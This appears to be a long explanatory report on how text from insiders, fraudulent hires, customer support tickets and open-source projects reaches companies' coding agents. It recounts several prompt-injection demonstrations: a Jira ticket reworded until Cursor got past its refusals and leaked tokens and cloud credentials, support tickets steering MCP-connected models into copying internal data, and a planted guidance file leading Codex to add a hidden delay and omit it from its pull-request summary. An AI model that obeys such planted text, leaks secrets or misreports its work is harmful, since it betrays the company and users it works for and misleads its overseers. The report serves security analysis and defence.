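GitHub has long recommended narrower access for temporary workers. A version of its *Converting an organization member to an outside collaborator* archived in 2021 gives consultants and temporary employees as examples of people who may need access to only certain repositories. According to Packt's *Outside collaborators*, outside collaborators do not inherit the base permission or see internal repositories. If the company in the example made its 100 contractor members outside collaborators, the number of people able to write to the billing agent would fall only from 2,104 to 2,004,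 because most of them are staff who get write access from the base permission.

In other respects, the company has less control over outside collaborators than over its staff. GitHub's *Adding outside collaborators to repositories in your organization* states that they need not use the company's single sign-on system, the central login that normally checks employees' identities. They do have to use two-factor authentication if the organisation requires it. GitHub's *Setting permissions for adding outside collaborators* adds that, by default, anyone with the Admin role in a repository can invite them, and that only customers on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan can limit invitations to the organisation's owners. The engineer who runs one project may therefore decide whether a supplier's employee can write text that a coding agent reads.

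The author associations that GitHub attaches to issues and comments do little to help an agent tell these people apart. A "member" belongs to the organisation that owns the repository, and a "collaborator" has been invited to the repository. There is no association for contractors or teams. In the example, the 2,100 members range from the billing engineers to a contractor in the marketing department. A filter that accepted comments only from members would let that contractor's through and reject those of the three outside collaborators who help maintain the billing code. GitLab does have a separate category for external users, who need explicit access even to internal projects.

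A company that gives a supplier's staff write access may also depend on the supplier's hiring checks. In July 2026, an FBI official announced that investigators had just found a North Korean working remotely in IT for the US federal government. 설 (2026), *"북한인인 줄도 몰랐다"⋯美 연방정부까지 뚫은 北 IT 인력*, a Korean-language news report, cites an analysis by Federal News Network that the worker may have been a contractor, because direct federal employment involves an extensive background check. The report also describes an earlier case in which a court sentenced a Maryland man to 15 months in prison for helping a North Korean in China work on a software contract for the Federal Aviation Administration.

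### Accounts that someone else is using

A person who steals an employee's password or access token gets that employee's role in every repository the credential opens. Some credentials don't belong to a particular employee. A deploy key, for example, gives a machine access to a repository, and GitHub warns that anyone who holds the private half of the key can use it, even after leaving the organisation. If the company uses agents, a thief may be able to reach an administrator's agent with only an ordinary account that can open a ticket. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* describes how an attacker impersonating an administrator could have used a built-in agent to create a new account with full access.

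Other impostors get their accounts by being hired. North Korea's government places remote IT workers in foreign companies under stolen or borrowed identities and takes most of their pay. A paid helper in the United States often keeps the employer's laptop online at home, so that the worker can control it from abroad and appear to be in the country. Investigators call a house full of such laptops a laptop farm.

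Fortune (2025) reported that hundreds of Fortune 500 companies had hired thousands of North Korean IT workers, and cited UN estimates that the workers earn the North Korean regime between $250 million and $600 million a year. The FBI's public notice *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026) also puts the number of workers in the thousands.

US prosecutions give a closer view of individual networks:

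- In April 2026, the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* described a network that used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. Its workers gained access to source code, and one of them reached export-controlled technical data at a defence contractor in California.
- In October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced actions against schemes that had affected more than 70 US companies. The authorities charged 14 people, seized about 187 devices and carried out operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, reports that the employers were in 17 states and included cybersecurity firms.

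These figures count fraudulent jobs, not attacks on agents. They matter because each job can give the worker an account that looks trustworthy in all the company's records. The FBI reports that North Korean workers increasingly pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, to do the work the workers themselves were hired to do. A comment in a private repository could therefore be written by a freelancer but come from an account that a North Korean worker controls under an American's stolen identity.

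Companies can't easily screen these people out. The FBI says no single sign reliably identifies them, because much of what they do looks like ordinary remote work. It also says aggressive screening is unusually likely to harm legitimate employees. It recommends combining many weak signals throughout a person's employment, which may take time. Until the company finds the impostor, its agents will read that person's tickets and comments like anyone else's.

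### Would an insider need an agent?

One view is that prompt injection adds little to the risk that insiders have always posed. An employee who wants to damage the company's billing system has more direct ways to do it than writing instructions for an agent to read. The company also knows who its employees are, can dismiss or sue them, and has already trusted many of them with its code.

Strangers posted most of the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census of public GitHub, which is some evidence that people who work on a project under their own names rarely attack its agents. The evidence is limited, because an attacker can post to a public project without being an insider, whereas posting directly to a private repository requires being an insider or using an insider's account.

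The objection also assumes that the insider could do the same harm without the agent, and in AppOmni's test this was false. The ordinary user could not open the other ticket or hand out administrator roles, but the administrator's agent could. It was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The way to test the objection in any particular company is to compare what the writer may do with what the agent may do:

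| Writer | What the agent can reach | What a planted instruction could add |
|---|---|---|
| Billing engineer with Write | The billing repository, with Write | Little: the engineer can already push code and edit the automated workflows |
| Colleague with Read | The billing repository, with Write | Changes to code, workflows and other people's comments |
| Billing engineer with Write | Everything an organisation owner can reach | Access to every other repository |
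| GitLab Guest | Private code, with permission to reply in tickets | A view of code that guests can't open |

The objection holds only in the first row. Suppose the agent in the example company has Write in the billing repository and no other access. If the base permission is Read, 2,084 of the 2,104 possible writers have less power than the agent and could gain from steering it. If the base permission is none, the outside collaborator with Read is the only one of the 21 possible writers who could gain. If an organisation owner then starts the agent with the owner's full access, the number rises from one to 16, because the engineers and contractors with Write now also have less power than the agent.

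A company can protect its main branch and require a second person to approve each change, even when the change comes from someone with Write access. On GitHub, only someone with Admin access can merge without that approval. If the company counts an agent's approval as the second one, an engineer who can influence the agent no longer has to persuade a colleague. Isbarov and colleagues showed a version of this when a guidance file kept Claude from reporting a security weakness in the code under review.

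Accountability is also weaker than it looks. When an agent uses the access of the person who started it, its actions may be logged under that person's name, and an investigator has to trace them back to the text that prompted them. The writer may have edited that text by then, which both GitHub and GitLab allow. If the writer is a fraudulent hire, the investigator may find the right account but learn only the name of the person whose identity was stolen.

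## How does text from customers and strangers reach a company's coding agents?

A stranger can't open an issue in a company's private repository, but anyone can write to the company's support address. Many companies copy support tickets into the tracker their engineers use, which coding agents also read. The copy often carries the name of an employee or a program instead of the person who wrote the ticket.

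### One email, step by step

Suppose someone emails the payroll company's support address to complain that its payslips show the wrong date. The support team works in Zendesk, which turns customers' emails into tickets, and the engineers work in Linear, an issue tracker similar to Jira. Linear's guide to the connector that syncs the two, *Zendesk*, describes what happens next.

A support employee opens the ticket in Zendesk and creates a Linear issue from it. The employee needs a Linear account because Linear creates the issue in their name. Linear can either copy the customer's message into the issue's description or have its AI agent read the whole conversation, including attachments, and write the title and description. Linear links the issue to the Zendesk ticket. When an engineer later asks a coding agent to fix the issue, the agent fetches the description.

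| Stage | Account shown as the author | What a reader can still learn about the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The sender | The sender's address, which may be forged |
| Ticket in Zendesk | The customer | The address and the whole conversation |
| Issue in Linear | The support employee | The Zendesk ticket, by following the link |
| Request to the agent | The engineer | The issue's number |
| Agent's context | Whichever account the tracker passes on, if any | The Zendesk ticket, if the agent has access to Zendesk |

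The link is more useful to a person than to an agent. An engineer who wonders where the complaint came from can click the link, but the agent can open it only if someone has connected the agent to Zendesk, and it has little reason to look. If the company lets the agent act only on issues written by employees, the agent can still act on this one, because Linear shows an employee as its author.

When Linear's agent writes the issue, it may leave out the customer's wording entirely. This could remove a planted instruction, and GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* recommends a similar arrangement as a defence, in which one agent reads the untrusted text and a second agent, which can post comments, sees only the first agent's summary. But the model that writes the summary has read the planted text and may repeat the instruction in different words. The engineers would then be unable to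 tell from the issue that a planted instruction had shaped it.

### GitLab Service Desk

GitLab's Service Desk turns emails into tickets inside a project without a connector. According to GitLab's *Use Service Desk*, the sender doesn't need to know anything about GitLab and receives an automatic confirmation after emailing an address. GitLab displays the sender's messages under a special user named Support Bot. The guide states that a project's visibility "does not affect Service Desk", so a stranger can email text into a private project as easily as into a public one.

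These tickets are confidential, so only members of the project can see them unless its owner makes them public. Confidentiality doesn't protect their integrity, though, because anyone with the address can submit text. The name Support Bot shows that a message came from outside, but every customer's messages appear under that name, so a filter that accepts Support Bot accepts messages from everyone who has the address.

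Outsiders can also join a thread that engineers started. An employee can convert an ordinary GitLab issue into a Service Desk ticket by adding an outsider's email address. The outsider's replies then become comments on the issue, and GitLab emails the outsider each new public comment. An agent that posts a public comment there is therefore sending an email outside the company, so an attacker who gets the agent to include private data in the comment doesn't need another way to get the data out.

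An outsider could sometimes work out a project's Service Desk address without being given it. *Public projects "Only Project Members" issues configuration bypass* (jimeno, March 2022) describes a test on a public project whose owner had restricted the issue tracker to members. GitLab built Service Desk addresses in a fixed pattern from details that anyone could see in a public project. jimeno worked out the address and sent an email, and about three minutes later an issue appeared in the restricted tracker. The proposed fix was to warn owners who turn on Service Desk in a public project and to change the documentation. Strangers can't look up the same details for a private project, but a company that uses Service Desk for support will give customers the address anyway.

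Two years later, *AI features reads unsanitized content when handling descriptions and comments* (joaxcar, 2024) showed that an emailed ticket could steer GitLab's AI features. GitLab removed some content from a message before displaying it, but its AI features read the original. joaxcar emailed a ticket that looked harmless on the page. When the project's owner asked GitLab's chat assistant to summarise it, the assistant instead showed the attacker's message, with a link to a page the attacker controlled.

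joaxcar used a public project, with GitLab's experimental features turned on. The report therefore doesn't show the attack working in a private one, although the sender didn't need to see the project once they had the address. The harm was also limited to misleading the person who read the summary, since the assistant ran no commands.

GitLab's agents can now do much more than summarise. GitLab names issues and comments as routes for prompt injection and cleans the output of tools on its servers. It also scans for injection attempts with a detector from the security company HiddenLayer, but by default the detector on GitLab.com only logs what it finds. The chat assistant needs the user's approval before it changes anything in GitLab, but automated agents, which GitLab calls flows, do not. For flows, GitLab relies on an isolated environment that blocks outside connections but lets them write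 to GitLab within the customer's own group of projects. If a flow can comment on a Service Desk ticket, that block may not help, because GitLab would email the comment to the outsider who opened the ticket. GitLab's assessment of each type of agent counts public material from outside the group as untrusted data, but does not mention emailed tickets inside the group.

### From a Jira ticket to a developer's secrets

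Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, from August 2025, examines what can happen once a ticket reaches a developer's machine. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, tested Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor read Jira through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which gives an AI application access to another program's data and functions. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*.

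Many companies automatically copy Zendesk support tickets into Jira, so an outsider can put text into Jira by sending an email. Zenity Labs' published tests start with a ticket already in Jira and assume that an email could have put it there. The tests also depend on Cursor's auto-run mode, in which the agent uses its tools without asking the developer each time. Zenity Labs says this configuration is common because approving every action is tiring.

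In the first test, the researcher asked Cursor to help with a ticket that contained instructions to collect secrets from the repository. Cursor refused, citing good security practice. After the researcher reworded the ticket, Cursor found an access token in the repository and disclosed it. According to Zenity Labs, the agent can send out such a secret by making a request to the attacker's website or by posting a comment on the Jira ticket. The comment is especially useful to the attacker if the connector copies comments back to Zendesk.

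In the second test, the researcher targeted files outside the repository by placing fake credentials for Amazon's cloud service on the machine. The researcher also turned on a Cursor setting meant to protect external files, but it did not stop Cursor from reading them. Cursor rejected several versions of the ticket before it followed one, found the credentials and prepared to send them to an outside site. Nothing left the machine because the researcher had switched off auto-run as a precaution. With auto-run on, Cursor would have sent the credentials without asking.

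The refusals show that the model's training offered some protection. But they did not stop an attacker who could keep submitting tickets, and a support desk accepts as many as people send. Zenity Labs does not say how many attempts it made, so its success rate is unknown. The tests used models from mid-2025, and newer models resist prompt injection better.

Zenity Labs reported the problem on 27 June 2025, and Cursor replied three days later that it was a known issue. Cursor advised users to review each MCP server before installing it and to connect only to those that "access trusted content". It also recommended a file that lists what the agent should not read. The advice about trusted content is hard to apply to Jira. The server belongs to a reputable company, and the tickets are in the customer's account, next to text by its own engineers. The developer decides once whether to connect,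 but whether the content deserves trust varies by ticket.

Atlassian, which makes Jira, now lets users assign a ticket to Cursor, mention Cursor in a comment, or write rules that automatically assign it certain tickets.

### When the answer goes back into the ticket

In two other tests from mid-2025, the attacker needed no connection to a website they controlled, because they could read the answer in the same place they had written the question.

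In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), of the security company Cato Networks, attacked Jira Service Management, Atlassian's support desk software. They played an outside customer who submits a support ticket with instructions for an AI model planted in it. A support engineer then processed the ticket with a model connected through Atlassian's MCP server. The model followed the instructions and copied internal data into the ticket, where the customer could read it. The customer had no access to the MCP server, but the model acted as a confused deputy, using the engineer's permissions to do what the customer wanted.

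Waizel and colleagues also describe an attack that they did not carry out. An attacker takes over the email account of a business partner who is allowed to submit feature requests, and plants text in a request. When a product manager uses AI to answer the request, the planted text makes the AI add a comment linking to a malicious page to every open Jira issue. A tester who had nothing to do with the request then clicks the link. Each comment would come from an internal session, so neither the tester nor an agent reading the issues would have an obvious reason to suspect that the attack came from a partner's mailbox.

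Cato recommends blocking AI tools from creating or editing items, or raising an alert when they try, and sells a product that does this. Willison (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, advises requiring a person to confirm before the AI posts any reply that an attacker might see. Willison could not tell whether Atlassian had fixed anything, and doubted that it could, because the server combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

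Atlassian has since released the server for general use. Administrators can now choose which AI applications may connect to it and see logs of what they do. Atlassian has also added tools for Jira Service Management that let a developer's agent work with the service desk's alerts and incident queues from a code editor. Restricting which applications can connect doesn't help when an approved application reads a stranger's ticket.

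More recently, PromptArmor, another security company, found a weakness in Atlassian's AI assistant, Rovo. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how planted text made Rovo send Jira tickets and internal documents to an attacker's website without asking the user, even when the user's company had turned off web search. The planted text came from a file the user uploaded, but PromptArmor lists support tickets among the other possible sources. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August.

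In the Supabase case, a customer's text reached the coding agent through the company's database, without a tracker or a connector. Supabase provides databases for apps, and a small company may keep its customers' support messages in the same database as its other data. In a test by the security company General Analysis, a developer asked Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One of the customer messages Cursor read contained planted instructions to copy private data from other parts of the database into the support thread, where the customer could see it. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, explains that Cursor was using a database role exempt from row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user can see.

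Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes some of this, arguing that MCP does not bypass row-level security and that the test used a role with higher privileges. That affects who is to blame, but the customer's instructions succeed either way. Supabase also reported in September 2025 that it knew of no customer who had lost data through MCP.

Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow instructions inside them, and tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also experimented with models that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk "but did not eliminate it". A read-only mode prevents the agent from writing to the database, which would have blocked the route that data took back to the attacker in General Analysis's test. Another mode confines the agent to one project. Supabase still considers prompt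 injection the main concern in read-only mode, since the agent can read private data and may have other ways to pass it on.

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live database with real customers in it. Following this advice would keep both customers' messages and the data worth stealing away from the agent. Supabase concedes that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database and no security team to insist on one. At the time, it was planning a setting to lock down riskier behaviour for projects with real customer data, and access tokens with narrower permissions.

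### Tickets assigned straight to an agent

In all of these support-ticket attacks, an employee asked an AI tool for help and could have read the ticket first. Newer products can start a coding agent before anyone has read the ticket.

Over about six months, Linear connected customer messages to coding agents. Linear (2025) announced in December that its agent could file issues from Zendesk, the customer chat program Intercom and recordings of sales calls, and that bots in the messaging program Slack could ask it to create issues. In June 2026, Linear (2026) added coding sessions, in which the agent uses Claude Code or Codex to change a company's software. The agent's context includes the issue, related discussions and customer requests. It can investigate a new report and attempt a fix before an engineer sees it. Linear resolves roughly 30% of its own incoming bug reports this way. Users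 can also hand the work to another company's agent. Linear's *Make product operations self-driving* shows a single Slack message that creates an issue from a conversation and delegates it to Cursor.

GitHub's Copilot agent began working on Jira issues in a public preview in March 2026. According to GitHub (2026), it reads the issue's description and comments, makes the changes independently and opens a draft pull request. In July, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent for Linear is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of a similar integration with Linear.

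An administrator can also set Jira to start Copilot, Cursor or Claude whenever someone creates a ticket or changes one of its fields, as Atlassian's *Use third-party coding agents in Jira automation* explains. In an example from Atlassian's *Connect any coding agent to your system of record*, a support desk alert in Jira Service Management leads to a bug report in Jira, which starts an agent. The agent looks up internal documents, finds the cause and drafts a fix. Machines usually generate alerts, but strangers can influence them too, for instance by submitting false error reports to a monitoring tool, as Muncaster (2026) describes in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

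The next table compares what the products' guides specify about starting an agent and about the origin of the text it reads.

| Product | Who or what can start the agent | Text from the ticket | Check on who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Jira | A user with write access to the repository, or a rule | Title, description, labels, comments and custom fields | None mentioned |
| Claude Agent for Jira | A user who assigns the ticket or mentions the agent, or a rule | Summary and description, plus the comment that mentions the agent | None mentioned |
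| Other companies' agents in Linear | A user who delegates the issue or mentions the agent | The issue, the comment that started the session and earlier comments | None mentioned |
| Linear's automations | A schedule or an event, such as a new issue | The issue and related material | Yes, before an issue starts a run |

Anyone who starts Copilot from Jira needs write access on GitHub, but the people who wrote the ticket's description or comments do not, so indirect triggering is possible here too. Atlassian's *Set up Claude Agent for Jira* says that Claude receives less of the ticket's text, without earlier comments. This doesn't keep out an outsider's words when they are in the description, as they often are in tickets copied from a support desk. Linear's *Developing the Agent Interaction*, written for companies that connect their own agents, does not mention a way to mark text that came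 from outside the company.

A company can add its own check by putting conditions in Jira's rules or, in Linear, by restricting automatic coding to issues with a certain label or creator. But a condition on the creator would still let through an issue made from a Zendesk ticket, unless the connector had labelled it.

Linear has gone furthest towards checking where text comes from. Linear's *Automations* explains that whether an issue can start an automation depends on its source and on who submitted or reviewed its content, "not simply whether it was created inside Linear". Issues from Slack messages or emails can't start an automation until the workspace's owners have allowed that source and someone has enabled it for that automation. If an automation responds directly to Slack messages, Linear ignores messages from guests and from channels shared with other companies.

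In Linear, a message in a Slack channel shared with another company can't start an automation, but a running automation connected to Slack can read the channel's history if the channel is public within the workspace. A stranger's text may therefore still reach the agent when someone else starts the run. Linear also warns that an automation with web access can send the company's content to outside services.

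Atlassian limits what its own coding agent, Rovo Dev, can reach. *Enable Jira MCP tool access for Rovo Dev in Jira Automation*, a customer request in Atlassian's public tracker, explains that a session started by an automation rule runs with the permissions of the person who created the rule, no matter who triggered it. To reduce the risk of prompt injection, Atlassian removes the agent's access to Jira and to Confluence, its program for internal documents. The agent can copy the repository, create a branch and open a draft pull request, but it can't open the ticket itself. A stranger's text would reach it only if the rule passed the text along. Atlassian's *自動化で Jira Coding Agent を使用する*, a Japanese help page, describes the same restricted mode for the Jira Coding Agent.

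The customer wants the restriction lifted, because an agent that can't read a bug's description is little help in fixing it. Biba's strict policy has the same drawback. The restriction applies only to rules, so when an employee assigns the same ticket directly to Rovo Dev, the agent keeps its full access, even if a stranger wrote the description.

Most of these agents finish by opening a draft pull request, which a person must approve before the code becomes part of the product. This review helps guard against planted code, but it comes too late to stop a leak. In the Cato and Zenity tests, the agent disclosed data while working on the ticket, before there was anything to review. Linear reduces what a coding session can leak by letting a company mark some passwords and keys as secret, which makes them available during environment setup but not while the agent runs.

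GitHub warns that Copilot adds the context it captured from Jira to the pull request, where everyone can see it if the repository is public. Claude Agent for Jira opens its pull requests from a service account, so a reviewer sees a program's name even if a customer's email prompted the change.

### Has anyone used this route in a real attack?

No confirmed attack on a company's coding agent through a support ticket appears to be public as of early December 2026. The cases from GitLab, Zenity, Cato and Supabase were all demonstrations by researchers, who wrote the tickets themselves.

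Nakibly and Babo's census includes the closest real attempt, a backdoor request that reached GitHub through a Discord game bot. The issue appeared under the bot's name, just as a customer's complaint appears under Support Bot. But the repository was public, and the census does not establish that the agent complied.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents.

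The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Outside researchers can't see support tickets or private trackers, so only the company or its software suppliers could do a similar census there. A leak may also leave the company little evidence. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user who reopened the conversation with Rovo found an ordinary-looking answer and no trace of the attack.

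## How does text from open-source projects get into private repositories?

Open-source text enters private repositories in bulk, unlike support tickets, which arrive one at a time. It comes with code that the company's own engineers chose to use, and it can stay in a repository for years. Besides code, an open-source project contains READMEs, comments in source files, changelogs (lists of what changed in each version) and often guidance files for coding agents. A company that copies the code usually copies these too. Programmers call the original project upstream and the company's copy downstream.

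### How much open source a company holds

Black Duck's *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026) covers 947 commercial codebases that the company audited between November 2024 and October 2025 for mergers, regulatory compliance and internal risk checks. Open source was present in 98% of them. The average application had 1,180 open-source components, 30% more than a year earlier. An older Black Duck article, *The OSSRA report*, reported that open source made up 70% to 75% of the code at technology companies involved in mergers and acquisitions.

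These figures show how many upstream projects a typical company depends on, but not how much of their text its agents read. Black Duck found 84% of the components automatically, mainly through package managers, programs that download the libraries a project lists by name and version. For these libraries, the company's repository may hold only the list. Finding the other 16% took deeper analysis. They include libraries copied into the repository, where an agent can open them, but also pasted snippets and compiled files with little readable text.

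Text from a library can reach an agent even if the repository only lists the library as a dependency. The package manager installs the library's files on the machine where the agent works, and anything the library prints can end up in the test results that the agent reads.

### Four ways in

| Route | Text that arrives | Who reviews it in the company | Account shown as the author |
|---|---|---|---|
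| Mirror of an upstream repository | All files, branch names and commit messages | Usually nobody | A user of the company's project for the update, and the upstream author for each commit |
| Private fork that merges upstream changes | The same, for the branches it follows | The engineer who merges, or nobody if a scheduled job does it | The engineer, or the user whose token the job uses |
| Code copied into the company's own files | Comments, READMEs and any guidance files in the copied folder | Whoever approves the pull request that adds it | The engineer who copied it |
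| Pull request from an update bot | Release notes, changelog entries and commit titles | Whoever approves the update | The bot |

A mirror is a copy of a repository that software keeps up to date. GitLab's *Pull from a remote repository* describes a mirror that automatically copies the open-source project's branches, tags and commits 30 minutes after the previous pull. It doesn't copy issues, so a stranger's text reaches the mirror only if it first gets into the project's files or history. In an old GitLab help page, *Repository mirroring*, the company chooses one of its users to appear in the activity feed as the author of every update.

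Deleting a branch on only one side doesn't reliably remove bad text from a mirror. If upstream deletes a branch, GitLab keeps the company's copy. If the company deletes a branch that still exists upstream, the next pull restores it. A company can also have each update start automated workflows, which run with the credentials of whoever set up the mirror. GitLab warns that a malicious upstream maintainer could use this to try to steal stored secrets, and recommends the setting only for a company's own projects or those with trusted maintainers. If one of those workflows runs an agent, the agent can read upstream's text while running with an employee's permissions.

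A private fork combines an open-source project's code with the company's changes. An engineer may merge new upstream work by hand, or a scheduled job can do it. One script listed by ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, fetches the latest upstream version, reapplies the company's changes and pushes the result to the main branch using a GitLab user's name and token. The script stops if the two sets of changes conflict, but a new paragraph in the upstream README rarely causes a conflict.

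An engineer copies a library's folder into the company's repository and opens a pull request. The reviewer sees perhaps thousands of new lines under a colleague's name. If the folder includes a guidance file, such as AGENTS.md, an agent may load it as project instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* points out that these files can sit anywhere in the container where OpenAI's Codex works. Even if the library's maintainers wrote the file in good faith for their own contributors' agents, it would still direct the company's agent.

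Companies often keep using old versions of the open-source code they have copied or downloaded. SC Media's *Open-source vulnerabilities per codebase surge by 107%* reports that only 7% of the components in Black Duck's audits were the latest version, and 41% were at least ten versions behind. Text planted upstream would therefore reach many companies slowly, but it could also stay in their code long after the upstream project had removed it.

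### Inside an update bot's pull request

Update bots are meant to shorten that delay. When a library releases a new version, the bot opens a pull request that changes the version number in the company's list. The two best-known bots are GitHub's Dependabot and the open-source Renovate. The change may be only one or two lines, but the description can run to several pages, and most of that text comes from the library's project.

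In March 2026, Dependabot opened a typical one in a public repository of Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, to update a library that processes Markdown. ecosyste.ms' *build(deps): bump league/commonmark from 2.7.1 to 2.8.1* (2026) preserves the description, which has these parts:

| Part of the description | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|
| Opening line with the library's name and both version numbers | Dependabot |
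| Release notes for the two new versions | Upstream's maintainers |
| Changelog entries for the same versions | Whoever edited upstream's changelog |
| Titles of ten commits, with a link to the rest | The author of each commit |
| Compatibility score and list of commands | Dependabot |

All of this text appears under the account dependabot[bot]. Two of the ten commit titles record merges from other people's forks, and each includes the fork's branch name, which the contributor can choose. Someone who gets a small fix accepted upstream can therefore put a few words into update pull requests in downstream projects, including private ones, without having an account in any of them.

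Renovate's documentation describes a similar process. The bot gets the address of the library's source code from the package registry, then looks there for release notes and files with common changelog names. It puts the entries for the versions covered by the update in the pull request's description. This also works for companies that keep their code on their own servers, if they give Renovate a token for reading GitHub. One setting turns changelogs off, and another adds them to the commit, which makes them part of the repository's history, though Renovate advises against this because of their size.

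GitHub's *Dependabot now supports fetching release notes and changelogs for Docker images* (2023) announced that Dependabot could also fetch release notes, changelogs and commit history for updates to Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The image must have a label giving the address of its source repository.

The bots clean this text, but mainly for reasons other than protecting agents. An old version of Dependabot, documented on RubyDoc.info's *Class* page, has a component that rewrites links to GitHub issues and mentions of GitHub users, because otherwise every downstream update could notify people upstream. According to a comment in the code, cleaning the HTML is left to GitHub, which protects a person viewing the web page but not necessarily an agent that receives the raw text. In a later version on RubyDoc.info, the component defaults to a mode of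 its Markdown library that leaves out raw HTML, which should remove hidden HTML comments where Dependabot applies it. Neither version looks for instructions in visible text, and Renovate's documentation mentions only formatting and filtering by version.

Nakibly and Babo excluded posts by known bots from their census of hidden text, so their results don't measure how often upstream projects plant text in release notes.

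### What disappears in the merge

Suppose the payroll company copies an open-source date library into its repository to fix the payslips. The reviewer checks that the dates are right and the tests pass. The library's README includes a paragraph with instructions for contributors to run a setup script before changing anything. The reviewer skips that paragraph, since nobody at the company plans to contribute to the library. Six months later, an agent with a ticket about dates opens the folder, reads the README and may run the script.

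Once an open-source project's README is on the company's main branch, it is an ordinary company file. GitHub's filter for agents gives a high level of trust to merged files and to posts by known bots. If the company mirrored or merged upstream's commits, the repository's history can still show where the text came from, because each commit keeps its author's name. An agent that opens a file doesn't see that history unless it looks it up. If an engineer copied the code in instead, the history may not show the original source, because it starts with the engineer who added the folder. Copying can therefore remove the record of both the source and the path, which Biba wanted a system to know.

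Approving a library's code does not establish that its documentation is safe for a coding agent to read. Reviewers check what the code does when it runs, but few read a README with an eye to what an agent might do after reading it. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) argues that existing frameworks for supply-chain security do not address instructions in documentation, because they concentrate on build systems, package names and malicious code. It also cites a survey of 30 companies and government bodies that ranked trust in documentation among the main supply-chain problems.

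### Cases and tests

Johannes Link, who opposes generative AI, maintains jqwik, a widely used Java testing library. In May 2026, he released a version that printed an instruction for other people's coding agents to delete the tests and code that used jqwik. The instruction disappeared from an interactive terminal but remained in logs and in the output that agents read.

Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) recounts that two days later, a developer noticed a strange line in the logs after a Dependabot update and traced it to jqwik. The release notes had not mentioned it, though Link later added a warning. In the documented case, Claude Code flagged the instruction and refused to follow it, and Snyk judged that the real impact was limited. The next version told agents only to avoid the library and ignore its test results. In a project that used jqwik,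 the update could change nothing but a version number. The instruction did not have to enter the repository, because it reached the agent when the tests ran.

In a test from July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up locations. They changed its README and added several files, including a malicious program that none of the library's own code used. They then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Their *Exploit Brief* reports that both agents ran the malicious program without asking the user. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and with GPT-5.5, although Khlaaf and Milanov had designed it only for Claude Code.

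Both agents were running in modes that use a second model to decide which commands are safe enough to run without approval. The brief gives no success rate. The researchers added the attack to their own copy of the project instead of getting it accepted upstream. They argue that a hijacked upstream project could deliver the same files through automatic updates, and that a company would trigger the attack by using an agent to check those updates.

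Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that the weakness exists but disagrees that it rules out using agents for security work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli blames a set-up that gives one process untrusted text, a command line and a sensitive environment, with only a safety classifier separating them. Mahammadli also notes that the more advanced models sometimes spotted inconsistencies in the files and ran the program anyway.

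Text can also lead an agent to fetch malicious code that isn't in the project. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, edited only a project's setup files, such as its README or list of required libraries, and checked in twelve scenarios whether agents would install what the files named. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings of well-known libraries but sometimes missed more plausible false names. Almost no agents noticed when the instructions told them to download from an untrusted registry. The same model could catch an attack in one coding tool and install the package in another, so a company can't judge its exposure from the model alone. In a single demonstration, *ImportSnare* (2025) got GitHub Copilot to recommend a malicious library by altering documentation that Copilot consulted.

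These results show that upstream text can steer an agent, but not that attackers often try to do this. Nakibly and Babo found attacks in only four of two million popular READMEs.

### Why not just ship malicious code?

Anyone who controls an upstream project can already put malicious code in it, and a company that installs the library will probably run that code. Planting text for an agent would then be a roundabout way to do what the attacker could do directly.

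In July 2025, NVIDIA's security team reported a test on Codex to OpenAI. A developer asked Codex to change a greeting in a small program that used a malicious library. When the library ran, it wrote a guidance file into the project. Codex followed the file's instructions, added a five-minute delay to the program and left the delay out of its summary of the pull request. OpenAI concluded that the attack did not add significantly to the risk a compromised library already poses, and planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, since the library had to run its own code before it could write the file.

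Attackers' choices so far support OpenAI's view. Of the malicious packages that Black Duck identified, 34% were legitimate packages that attackers had hijacked, often by taking over a maintainer's account. In the 2025 Shai-Hulud campaign, for example, attackers used maintainers' accounts to add ordinary credential-stealing malware to their packages. Code does the same thing every time it runs, while the effect of planted text depends on which model reads it. Claude Code, for instance, refused to follow the text planted in jqwik.

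The argument is weaker when upstream text can affect an agent without any upstream code running. A company may mirror a project for reference and never build it, or copy a library and use only part of it. Malicious code in the unused part does nothing, but an agent that searches the folder can still read its comments. In the geopy test, the malicious program would not have run if the README had not led the agents to it.

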